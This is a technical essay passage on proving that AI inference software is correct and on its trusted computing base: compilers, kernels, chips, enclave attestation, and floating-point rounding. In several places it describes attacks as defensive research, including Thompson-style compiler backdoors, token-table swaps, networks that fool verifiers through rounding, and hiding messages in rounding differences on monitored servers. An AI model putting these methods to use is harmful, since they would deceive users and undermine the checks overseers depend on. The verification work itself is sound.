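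Carlini's program has an unsafe loader for its vocabulary file and a safe one for its weight file. The vocabulary file determines how much text the program copies into each buffer, so a hostile file can overrun it. The weight file is a sequence of 32-bit numbers with no lengths in it. The program calculates the size of each matrix itself and reads exactly that many bytes, so a hostile weight file can supply bad numbers but can't make the loader write outside a matrix.

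A flat file's weakness is that nothing in it describes the model. Carlini's program determines the size of GPT-2 from the sixth and eighth characters of the path to the weight file, so renaming the file can make it load the right numbers into matrices of the wrong shape. If a download stops halfway, the program fills the missing weights with zeros and starts the conversation anyway. Checking the file's length would prevent both errors. GPT-2 small has 124,439,808 four-byte weights, so its file must be exactly 497,759,232 bytes long, and a program built for that one model can reject any other length.

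The length check would not catch a file of the right size with the wrong contents. An attacker who can edit the token table could swap the entries for "yes" and "no", and the program would print the opposite of the answer the network picked, even though every matrix product was correct. To rule this out, a specification has to cover the token table as well as the network. The user also has to confirm that the table and weights are the ones the developer released, usually by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file.

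Fingerprints are less useful when somebody has converted the weights. Small programs often avoid complicated formats by moving the work into a separate tool. *qwen3.c* uses a Python script to rewrite a released model in the program's own simpler format. Colibrì does the same with GLM-5.2. That conversion starts from 756 GB of weights and can take a day, so *GLM-5.2 — colibrì int4 container (~370 GB)* offers the converted weights for download. The converter, like the training software, is outside the trusted base for the claim that the program computes the function its file defines. But a user who wants to know that the file came from the model GLM's developers released has to trust the converter and whoever ran it, or repeat the conversion and compare the files.

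## What else must be trusted beneath the program?

An inference program with a complete proof still depends on a compiler, an operating system and a chip, and usually on a maths library, a device driver and firmware. Researchers have built verified versions of several of these layers, but only for small, slow computers. The accelerators that run frontier models have no verified equivalent.

A proof about the program does rule out one large class of attack. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* explains why. An attacker who could inject code into a program could make it do anything, including something its specification forbids, so a program with such a hole could not pass the proof. A proved loader therefore can't have buffer overruns like Carlini's that let a file take control, even if its specification never mentions them. But this assumes that the machine runs the program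 as written, and every layer below can break that assumption:

| Layer | What a fault or planted change could do | Verified alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Turn correct source code into wrong machine code | Yes, for C and a dialect of ML |
| Maths library | Return a wrong exponential for some inputs | Feasible for the few functions needed |
| Operating system | Alter weights, read prompts, replace answers | Yes, for a minimal kernel |
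| Accelerator driver and firmware | Run the wrong routine, or mix up users' data | None for mainstream accelerators |
| Chip | Miscalculate, or respond to a hidden trigger | Only for simple processors |

### Compilers and maths libraries

In August 2025 some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced part of the trouble to XLA, the compiler that produces instructions for Google's TPU chips. To choose a token, the program used a fast operation that approximately finds the most probable candidates. Once compiled, that operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on.

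A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug until Anthropic's engineers removed it in August, believing they had fixed the cause. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact version of the operation. The other two issues were a routing error and a server misconfiguration, so a correct compiler would have prevented only one of the three. But in the case of the compiler bug, the weights were fine and a proof about the source code would not have helped.

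CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source code prescribes, provided the program never does anything that C leaves undefined. Writing past the end of an array is undefined, so the proof would no longer apply to Carlini's program once it overran a buffer.

According to *QED at Large* (2020), the original CompCert had about 35,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The compiler itself made up 13% of them, and the rest were specifications and proofs. By the time of Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011), CompCert had reached 50,000 lines and four person-years of work. A tool that generates random C programs found 79 bugs in the GCC compiler and 202 in LLVM, but none in CompCert's verified parts. Framatome uses CompCert for nuclear reactor protection, as Berard and Kreckel (2026) describe in *Certified Compilation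 in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*. In March 2026 CompCert also qualified for use on a flight computer for ATR 42/72 aircraft.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list what its users still have to trust:

- Coq's proof checker;
- the tool that translates Coq code into the language OCaml, and the OCaml compiler;
- unproved code that writes out the final assembly instructions;
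- an ordinary assembler and linker.

Bugs have turned up in CompCert's unproved code. One affected the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c in one step and is well suited to matrix multiplication. CompCert wrote some of these instructions with their arguments in the wrong order, which can turn 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 into 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. Nobody noticed for a while because CompCert used the instruction only when a programmer asked for it. Another bug, in the code for copying blocks of memory, silently produced wrong programs on four families of processor.

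Berard and Kreckel have since written a proved replacement for the copying code in a variant of CompCert. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* describes another safeguard, a separate tool called Valex that checks the finished executable against the assembly code CompCert generated.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of Standard ML, leaves fewer gaps because it generates machine code directly. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2024) describes it as bootstrapped, meaning it can compile itself. Its developers used it to compile itself inside the proof assistant HOL4, so the compiler's executable has its own correctness theorem. Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal model of the processor and some glue code for input and output. They would also have to write the inference program in ML instead of C.

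Verified compilers are taking less time to build. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had an AI coding tool write a 7,800-line proof for one stage of a compiler called CertiCoq. It took about 96 hours, while human experts had needed several months for a closely related proof. However, the AI had the human proof as a template, and the new proof's main theorem covers only programs that finish running.

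Compilers usually leave functions such as exp and tanh to a maths library, but a small inference program can include its own versions of the four it needs. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer checking a million values a second could compare every result for one function with a high-precision reference in about 72 minutes.

### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's reply

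A compiler can also be malicious, even when its source code is clean. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust":

1. Change the C compiler so that it recognises the source code of the Unix login program and adds a secret password when compiling it.
2. Change the compiler again so that it recognises its own source code and inserts both changes when compiling that.
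3. Compile this altered compiler, install the executable, and restore the original source code.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong, but recompiling either one reinserts the backdoor. A compiler like this could also recognise the routine that picks the highest logit and make it respond to a secret phrase. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, and warned that the same trick is even harder to detect at lower levels, such as in a processor's microcode.

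David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, first published in 2005, is a way to detect Thompson's backdoor. It tests a suspect compiler executable, A, using an unrelated compiler, T. First, T compiles A's source code to produce a new compiler, X. X contains different instructions from A because T generates code differently, but it should do the same job. X then compiles the same source code to produce Y. If A has no backdoor and was built by compiling its own source with itself, Y should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, Y and A will differ.

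T can be slow and old, as long as it can compile A's source. The method fails only if T contains a matching backdoor, so an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. The method also requires compilation to give the same result every time. A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source, but someone still has to read the source.

seL4's developers check the compiled program directly, so they don't have to trust the compiler. They use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but their check would catch a malicious change GCC introduced as well as an accidental one.

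### Operating systems

An operating system can normally access all of a program's memory, so it could change a weight after the program has loaded it correctly. Mainstream systems are far too big to prove correct. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, so a system of 20 million lines would have 20,000 to 60,000 bugs.

When seL4's developers completed their first proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line it covered. Heiser puts the work at 11 person-years. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now lists 1.3 million lines of proof, while the kernel has grown to only 10,000–12,000 lines.

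Heiser says the work of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. This favours tiny kernels that leave file systems, networking and drivers to separate programs, which can also be small. A second-year student wrote an Ethernet driver for LionsOS, a system built on seL4, in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. An inference program that reads one file and exchanges text with one person would need few of these separate programs.

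Running a program compiled by CompCert on seL4 does not automatically give a single proof that covers both. seL4's developers once tried compiling the kernel itself with CompCert. The resulting kernel ran more slowly, and *Compiling seL4 with CompCert* explains that the two proofs would not have combined anyway. The projects use different logics, and it is not certain that they make the same assumptions about what C code means. If their assumptions differ, the compiled system could contain an error even if both proofs are correct.

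### Chips, drivers and firmware

In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers incorrectly. It gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. Softmax and normalisation both use division, so a similar flaw could affect every layer of a language model. Individual chips can also go wrong. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Google engineers reported that a few cores per several thousand machines silently miscalculated. A proof about a chip's design can prevent errors like the Pentium's, but not manufacturing defects or wear.

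In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw and colleagues introduced Silver, a verified processor with a simple design, and connected it to CakeML. They proved a single theorem that runs from a program's source code down to a description of the hardware. This closes the gap between separate proofs. They also ran the system on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. Users must still trust the FPGA and the tools that turn the hardware description into circuits.

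GPUs are much harder to verify. Nvidia publishes the source of the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, but much of the remaining driver code, the firmware and the fast matrix library are closed. Nvidia writes some security firmware in SPARK, a language with tools that can prove the absence of errors such as buffer overruns, but this doesn't prove that the whole stack multiplies matrices correctly.

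Attaching a GPU also makes seL4's assumption that devices do not interfere with the kernel's memory harder to justify, because a GPU can read and write main memory without going through the processor. Hardware called an IOMMU can protect the kernel from a faulty GPU by restricting which memory the GPU can reach, but the GPU can still return a wrong answer. The remaining option is to check its results, which a later section discusses.

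### How fast the smallest stack would run

A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token, half of them multiplications and half additions. In a plain loop, each addition has to wait for the one before it, which takes about four processor cycles. On one core running at 3 billion cycles a second, a token takes

8 billion × 4 ÷ 3 billion ≈ 10.7 seconds.

A 500-token answer would take an hour and a half, and a 1,000-token prompt would add three hours before the answer began. Keeping four running totals at once removes most of the waiting and cuts the time to about 2.7 seconds per token. After that, memory becomes the limit. At two bytes per weight the model is 16 GB, and memory that delivers 20 GB a second takes 0.8 seconds to supply it.

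Conventional software gets close to that limit by using several cores and vector instructions, which process many numbers at once. But seL4's proof currently covers only one core, and CompCert does not convert ordinary loops into vector instructions. These figures also assume a desktop processor, which has no full correctness proof. A simple processor on an FPGA might run at 50 million cycles a second. At that speed, the plain loop would take almost 11 minutes per token, even if the processor handled each addition in as few cycles as the desktop processor.

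A fully verified stack is therefore practical for small networks, such as one that reads a sensor, but very slow for a modest language model with 8 billion weights. GLM-5.2 uses five times as many weights per token, so the plain desktop loop would need 53 seconds per token. An Nvidia H100 can read the 8-billion-weight model from its memory in about 5 milliseconds. Anyone who wants to run a frontier model at a useful speed has to trust an accelerator or find a way to check its results.

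### Confidential computing and attestation

Most people use large models on someone else's computer, so they also have to trust whoever operates it. Confidential computing aims to remove that operator from the TCB. The program runs in an enclave, a region of the machine that even its operating system can't read, and the hardware signs a statement of which software the enclave contains. That statement is called an attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that works roughly as follows:

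1. The model owner, the cloud provider and, ideally, the users inspect the enclave program's source code. Each can compile it and confirm that they all get the same executable.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the public key, and a certificate shows that the signing key is genuine.
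4. The model owner's key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one. If they match, it sends the key that unlocks the weights, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.
5. The user's device makes the same checks, then encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it.

The cloud operator's staff and ordinary system software can still shut the enclave down, but they should not be able to read the prompt or replace the program. Using an enclave adds the chip maker's design, firmware and signing keys to the TCB, along with the software that connects the enclave to the hardware. If a GPU does the arithmetic, the TCB also includes its maker's hardware, firmware and driver.

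The signing keys are especially sensitive. As Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce a valid report for any program without having the chip. Old software is also a risk because an enclave program with a flaw still produces genuine attestations. Key servers must stop accepting such a program once the flaw is known.

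Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is correct. It therefore complements a verified inference program, because a remote user can confirm that the machine loaded the exact executable the proof covers. But the measurement must include everything that affects the program's behaviour. Gloria Z reports that Trail of Bits, auditing WhatsApp's private AI system, repeatedly warned about settings and start-up options that a measurement might leave out.

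Physical access defeats much of this protection. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to observe traffic between a processor and its memory. The team recovered signing keys from current Intel hardware and showed that forged attestations could also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection. Chip makers generally don't promise to prevent such attacks. Attestation is therefore much better at ruling out tampering by a remote administrator than by a company or government that owns the building.

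One response is to rely on several chip makers. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues put fewer than 1,300 lines of code inside trusted hardware and split that hardware's job among chips from three vendors, so that breaking one vendor's chips does not expose the data. Their system assumes that the servers follow the protocol, so it keeps the data secret but does not prove that an answer is right.

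Cheap devices need a different design because their protected memory may be only tens of kilobytes. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) keeps the inference code out of a microcontroller's most privileged region and runs it in a separate protected environment. After each run, the privileged code signs a proof that ties the result to the request, the inference code and the model. This adds 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time.

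Kiri and colleagues report that their design cuts the trusted computing base by 95.64% compared with earlier designs. That reduction applies to the guarantee that a bug in the inference code can't expose the secrets in the privileged region. The inference code must still be trusted to produce the correct answer, and they leave the model provider responsible for getting it right. A verified inference program would fill that gap, though the guarantee still wouldn't cover physical attacks.

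### Tying the guarantee to one weights file

When a proof holds for every set of weights, users need another way to identify which set is running, such as a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, and changing a single bit of the file gives a very different number. Many files must share each hash, but finding two files with the same hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best known general method.

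A developer can write the expected hash into the inference program, which hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the two hashes differ. The guarantee changes from "the program computes the function that its weights define" to "the program computes the function defined by the file with this hash". The hashing code joins the TCB, but it can be proved correct too. Andrew Appel proved a C implementation of SHA-256 correct in 2015, using a model of C that connects to CompCert's. Hashing 16 GB at 300 MB a second takes about 53 seconds, which is as long as the plain loop needs for five tokens. The program does this once each time it starts.

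The program must hash the same bytes that it goes on to use. If it hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, someone could swap the file in between. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme can give two different models the same hash without any weakness in the hash function. For example, six numbers can form a matrix with two rows or one with three, and a hash of the numbers alone would be the same for both. The hash must therefore also cover the shapes, the token table and any settings that affect the output. Hashing the weights before compressing them to fewer bits causes a similar problem, because the hash then identifies the original numbers and not the ones the program multiplies.

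Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend an enclave program that can load many different models. Such a program's measurement is the same whichever model it runs, so the enclave must also include a hash of the weights in the signed report to prove to remote users which weights it is using.

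## What does "correct" mean when every arithmetic step rounds?

"Correct" can mean three things for a program that runs a neural network, because computers round most results and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. A specification can require an answer close to the exact one, an answer that matches the result of a prescribed sequence of steps to the last bit, or the use of whole numbers, which computers can add without rounding. The choice affects the program's speed and whether a guarantee proved on paper about a network still holds when a computer runs it.

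### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which is scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits.

Three-digit decimal numbers show the problem. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, so the grouping changes the total:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

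100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

The exact sum is 100.8. Adding the small numbers first gets closer to it, but both calculations follow the rules of three-digit arithmetic.

Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, which gave 102 different totals.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, with 768 or 3,072 terms in GPT-2 small's feed-forward step. The formula W₁u doesn't fix the order of addition, and different orders can round to different results, so a matrix product has no single correct answer at the level of bits. Fused multiply-add creates more variation because it rounds only once, after the addition, instead of after both the multiplication and the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 rounds to 1.00, so subtracting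 1 gives 0, but a fused instruction would return −0.0001.

### Why other people's requests change the answer

Fast software changes the order in which it adds numbers depending on the load. When a graphics chip processes many requests together, each core can work out complete sums on its own. With only a few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add the partial totals at the end. The same request can therefore produce different bits depending on how busy the chip is.

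Many engineers had blamed the hardware instead, on the theory that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab pointed out that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get identical bits each time. A whole forward pass is normally repeatable too, if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. Users can't control that, because they don't know who else is using the server.

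Rounding differences can change the text a language model produces. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each new token becomes part of the input, so a rounding difference that changes one token can change all the later ones.

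In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested several families of models and found real randomness only in some routines for compressed weights. Those routines added partial results in whatever order they arrived. The number of requests in a batch often changed the output, but the text of the other requests never did.

These differences can affect test scores. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. On the same problems, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports scores from 74.07% to 78.62% for one model run on four inference engines, though another model's scores varied by only 0.22 points. The engines differ in more than their order of summation, so rounding may not explain all of the larger gap.

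### Exact arithmetic with an error bound

The most permissive specification requires the program's output to lie within a stated distance of the exact result. For a sum of products, the standard bound follows from the error of a single rounding.

Let *u* be the largest relative error that one rounding can cause, which is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in the 32-bit format. In a sum of *n* products, each product goes through one rounding when the program multiplies and at most *n* − 1 more as it adds. If no number becomes too large or too small for the format, then

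|computed − exact| ≤ γ × (|x₁y₁| + … + |x_n y_n|),  where γ = nu / (1 − nu)

For 768 terms, γ is about 0.000046. The bound holds for every order of addition, so a fast engine can reorder the additions freely and still be correct.

However, the bound depends on the size of the products, not the size of the answer. If 768 products each have size 1 but nearly cancel, leaving a total of 0.01, the bound allows an error of 0.035, more than three times the answer. Actual errors are usually much smaller, since some roundings go up and others down, but a proof has to cover the worst case. The bound is weaker at lower precision. In bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format, *u* is 1/256, so *nu* is 3 for 768 terms and the formula gives no bound. Hardware for bfloat16 usually keeps the running total in 32 bits for this reason.

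Later layers can magnify earlier errors, so a worst-case bound for a whole language model may be too loose to be useful. *TAO* (2025) avoids this by giving each operation its own tolerance and checking operations separately. However, some of these tolerances come from measured errors rather than proofs.

Even a good bound on the error in the logits doesn't guarantee the same text. If every logit may be wrong by up to ε, the top token is safe only when it leads the next by more than 2ε, because one logit could fall by ε while the other rises by ε. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, compared an integer version of a small Qwen model with the floating-point original on 512 tokens. The largest logit error was 0.21, so a lead of more than 0.42 was enough to keep the top token unchanged. The top token was the same at 509 positions and differed at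 the other three, which were near-ties.

Cankaya warns that a dishonest operator could also exploit the tolerance by hiding messages in differences that inspectors dismiss as rounding, or by using those differences to disguise extra work on a monitored server.

### One fixed order, matched bit for bit

A stricter specification lists every step. It might require adding the products from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding each result to the nearest available number. The IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each basic operation, so every processor that follows it should produce the same bits.

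A small program for one user can do this with almost no extra work, since its loops already run in a fixed order. But some optimizations now change the specification. The faster loop described earlier, which keeps four running totals, groups the additions differently from the plain loop and so computes a slightly different function. Its developers would have to specify the four totals and use a compiler that doesn't rearrange the additions.

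Requiring repeatable output slows shared servers more. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with normal software and 42 seconds when each answer had to be independent of the load. The developers of SGLang, a widely used inference engine, soon cut the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A single request can still slow the whole server. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), total throughput fell by 56% when one of 11 requests needed repeatable output.

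By November 2026 the slowdown from making results repeatable had fallen much further. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and reports 5.4–6.9% more delay, whereas vLLM's own repeatable mode more than doubles the delay. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast GPU routines already give a request the same bits in any batch, and that differences arise from switching between routines. Their system, Detent, finds the few settings that depend on the batch and fixes them in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, while the engines' own repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Detent must be tuned for the expected traffic to reach that speed, and settings tuned for another kind of traffic can take about four times as long. It also assumes that each routine gives the same bits in any batch, which its users have to ensure.

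Cankaya's alternative is to leave the engine unchanged and record the batch size at each step, so the load becomes another input to the function. Anyone who also knows the hardware and software versions can repeat the calculation. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact bits that several Nvidia chips produce. Recording the batch size adds almost no work for the server, but the specification becomes much longer because it has to describe the chip's internal adders and the library's rules for choosing routines.

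### Whole-number arithmetic

Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order of addition doesn't affect the total. If weights and activations are whole numbers between −127 and 127, no product is larger than 16,129, and a sum of 3,072 products can't exceed about 49.5 million. That is far below the 32-bit integer limit of about 2.1 billion, so software can split the sum among any number of cores and get the same total.

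Rounding still happens, but only when someone converts the weights and when the program scales its results between steps. The specification can give a fixed rule for both. However, the converted network differs slightly from the one the developers trained.

Dunham (2026), in *On the Foundations of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes an integer-only engine that gave identical outputs on ARM and x86, the two main processor families. Dunham ran 82 comparisons on models with up to 6.7 billion weights and found no mismatches. The system has 99,000 lines of Rust, about 100 times as many as Cable's *qwen3.c* and more than eight times as many as the seL4 kernel. Much of that code probably has nothing to do with arithmetic, because the system also links machines on three continents and records their results on a blockchain. Karim mentions int-llm, an integer-only engine in plain C that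 is also reported to give identical output on different platforms.

The faulty thermometer network would give the same wrong answer on every processor, so identical results across platforms are not sufficient for trustworthy AI, although Dunham argues that they are both necessary and sufficient. TAO's tolerance checks suggest that they aren't always necessary either.

Karim's engine, tritify, ran a model with 107 billion weights across three computers, and its output matched a single machine's bit for bit. It is no faster than ordinary floating-point software, and its output still depends on how it groups tokens. Before each matrix product, tritify chooses a scale from the largest activation in the group, so one unusually large value changes the rounding of all the others. Giving each token its own scale would remove this dependence, at least for that step.

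Another problem in tritify shows that two machines can produce identical bits and both be wrong. The settings file for a mixture-of-experts model called OLMoE leaves out ε, the small constant in the normalisation formula. An early build assumed 0.000001 instead of 0.00001, and it chose the same experts as the reference version only 45.5% of the time. With the right constant, the choices matched in 508 of 512 cases. Comparing two machines that ran the early build would not have revealed the mistake, but checking the build against a specification that stated ε would have.

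### Why exponentials are harder than addition

A computer can work out the exact sum of two floating-point numbers and then round it. It can't do this for an exponential, because the exact value has digits that go on forever. It has to round an approximation instead, and sometimes the approximation isn't accurate enough to determine which way to round.

For example, the exponential of 0.00499 is 1.0050025 to seven decimal places, which rounds up to 1.01 at three significant digits. But an approximation accurate to within 0.00001 shows only that the value lies between about 1.00499 and 1.00501, so it could round to either 1.00 or 1.01. Computing more digits always determines the correct rounding eventually, but there is no simple way to know in advance how many digits a given input will need. Numerical programmers call this the table maker's dilemma.

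IEEE 754 doesn't require exponentials to round correctly, so results differ between maths libraries and chips. Cankaya found that the fast exponential on Nvidia's chips can be off by up to two units in the last binary place, and recorded its output for every 32-bit input to reproduce it.

A small verified program can avoid the dilemma if its specification defines "exp" as a particular lookup table, or sequence of additions and multiplications, close enough to the true function, rather than as the correctly rounded exponential. Karim's table for GELU, for instance, is accurate to within about 0.00005.

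### What the Lean libraries supply

Two libraries released in 2026 provide much of the groundwork for proofs like these in Lean. One, *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), defines what each floating-point operation should return and proves that its software returns that result for every input, including infinities and "not a number". It also proves the limit on a single rounding error, from which the bound on sums follows.

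The proof about the thermometer network has so far covered only exact arithmetic, and FloatLib's theorems can extend it to rounded arithmetic. For any two ordinary readings, one of the intermediate numbers is 0 and the other is the difference between the readings, rounded once. Adding 0 causes no further error, so the network returns the correctly rounded difference unless that difference is too large for the format. If both readings are positive and neither is more than twice the other, Sterbenz's lemma shows that the subtraction is exact, so readings of 3 and 5 give exactly 2.

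These proofs cover arithmetic done in software. The processor's own floating-point instructions are much faster, but anyone who uses them must still assume that the chip follows the same rules.

The other library covers P3109, a forthcoming standard for the very short numbers that AI chips increasingly use. In *FLoPS*, Chang, Park and Lim (2026) model its formats, which can have as few as three bits in total and one bit of precision. They found that a known method for splitting numbers loses some of its proved properties at one-bit precision, so proofs written for longer formats may not apply to shorter ones. They also found several errors in the draft standard, which its working group fixed. A proof about inference based on the faulty draft could have been logically sound but described the wrong arithmetic.

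### Guarantees that rounding breaks

Rounding also matters for proofs about the network itself. A common goal is to prove that an image classifier is robust, meaning that changing an image by less than a certain amount cannot alter its label. Most tools for proving robustness treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, but it runs in floating point.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how rounding can break a verifier's guarantee. They dimmed an image until a verifier only just declared it robust, then found a permitted variation for which the top two scores were almost equal. They then changed the pixels by tiny random amounts until rounding changed the result. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the networks, and broke the guarantee in 82 of 320 cases. The attack succeeded on between 8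 and 32 images, depending on the routine that did the arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard adjusted the starting images to lie at the edge of the guarantee, so their success rate is weak evidence about everyday inputs. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures starting from unaltered test images.

An attacker who supplies the weights can do far more. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect how a machine does its arithmetic. Consider the sum

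2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact answer is 1, and 64-bit arithmetic also gives 1. Evaluating the expression from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic loses the 1 to rounding and gives 0. A network can use that result to behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on the machine that runs it, and this backdoor needs no special input to trigger it. Szász and colleagues fooled every verifier they tested.

Some of those verifiers already allowed for rounding by tracking a lower and an upper limit for each number. That isn't enough if the machine running the network adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. For 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, both limits are exactly 1, but a machine that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0, which is outside those limits.

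A verified inference program with a bit-exact specification would remove this uncertainty, because it would state exactly which precision and order of operations the network will use. The proof about the weights would then have to follow the same arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder to compute than a proof over real numbers. Whole-number networks are a more promising target. Jia and Rinard recommend them as one way to make the verifier and the running program agree, and verifiers for networks whose weights take only two values already give exact results.

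## What has been proved about real inference software?

Researchers have proved that one complete inference engine gives repeatable answers, and that some individual operations match their specifications bit for bit. As of early December 2026, no published proof appears to show that a language model's whole inference program computes the function its weights define.

Existing proofs establish properties of different strengths. Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only the memory it should. Determinism means that it always gives the same answer to the same request, and functional correctness means that it gives the answer its specification requires.

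### MLCert, an early proof about a small network

In *Certifying the True Error* (2019), Bagnall and Stewart introduced MLCert, a system for proving how accurate a network will be on new data. They used TensorFlow, an unverified framework, to train a network to recognise handwritten digits. A script then copied the weights into the proof assistant Coq, which turned the network into an executable program. The network had ten hidden units and 7,940 weights, while GPT-2 small has almost 16,000 times as many weights.

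Their theorem limits how far a network's accuracy on new digits can fall below its measured accuracy. If someone tests the network on *m* fresh examples, the chance that the test overstates its true accuracy by more than ε is at most

exp(−2ε²m)

With 40,000 examples and an ε of 0.016, the probability is about one in a billion. A version with 2-bit weights scored 92.6% on the test, so its true accuracy is almost certainly at least 91%. If only the training examples are available, the formula has to be multiplied by the number of possible networks, here 2¹⁵⁹⁴⁴, and the guaranteed accuracy drops to 77%.

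The theorem holds regardless of how TensorFlow found the weights. It requires new digits to come from the same source as the test digits, so its guarantee doesn't apply if the inputs change later.

MLCert also does not show that the program computes the function its weights define. Bagnall and Stewart took the floating-point operations as given and proved nothing about them. If the program multiplied wrongly in the same way every time, its test score would fall, but the theorem would still hold, because it concerns only how well the program performs.

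### Memory safety

Production engines have many memory bugs that a proof could rule out. vLLM and SGLang reserve one large region of GPU memory for the KV cache, divide it into blocks, and keep a table of which blocks each request uses. Conversations that begin with the same words share the blocks for those words. In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 29 past bugs in this bookkeeping, 7 in vLLM and 22 in SGLang. Their tool then found eight more.

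In one of the old bugs, SGLang freed a cache block that still held the shared opening "It is" and gave the block to another conversation, which overwrote it with "I see". The next request that began "It is" then got a reply based on "I see". Nothing crashed, because every read and write stayed inside the region reserved for the cache. Ordinary memory checkers miss such errors for the same reason, and a proof that showed only that each address was in bounds would miss them too.

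KVGuard records which requests may use each block and whether the block has been filled, and checks every access against that record. This slows token generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. It is a testing tool, so it can find errors only in the runs it monitors.

Most proofs of memory safety in this field concern GPU kernels, the small programs that each run one operation on a graphics processor. A GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once. If two threads write to the same location, the result may depend on which finishes last, an error called a data race. The tool VerCors rules out data races with permissions. A thread needs a whole permission to write to a location and a fraction of one to read it. The permissions for a location never add up to more than one, so two threads can never hold permission to write to it at the same time.

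The kernel has to be annotated with these permissions. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do this for 100 kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for KernelBench, a collection of neural-network operations. VerCors proved 74 of them free of data races and illegal memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. The model couldn't work out the permissions for nine others. The remaining 17 failed because VerCors's automatic solver is erratic and may reject a correct program after a seemingly irrelevant change.

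A wrong annotation can't produce a false safety proof, because VerCors checks it against the code. But the model also wrote the conditions under which each proof applies, such as blocks of exactly 256 threads, and whoever runs the kernel has to meet them.

Chatterjee and colleagues also give an example of a data race that Nvidia's testing tool failed to find. In the code as printed, the race occurs only if each block has one or two threads. GPU programs normally use hundreds per block, so few users would ever encounter it.

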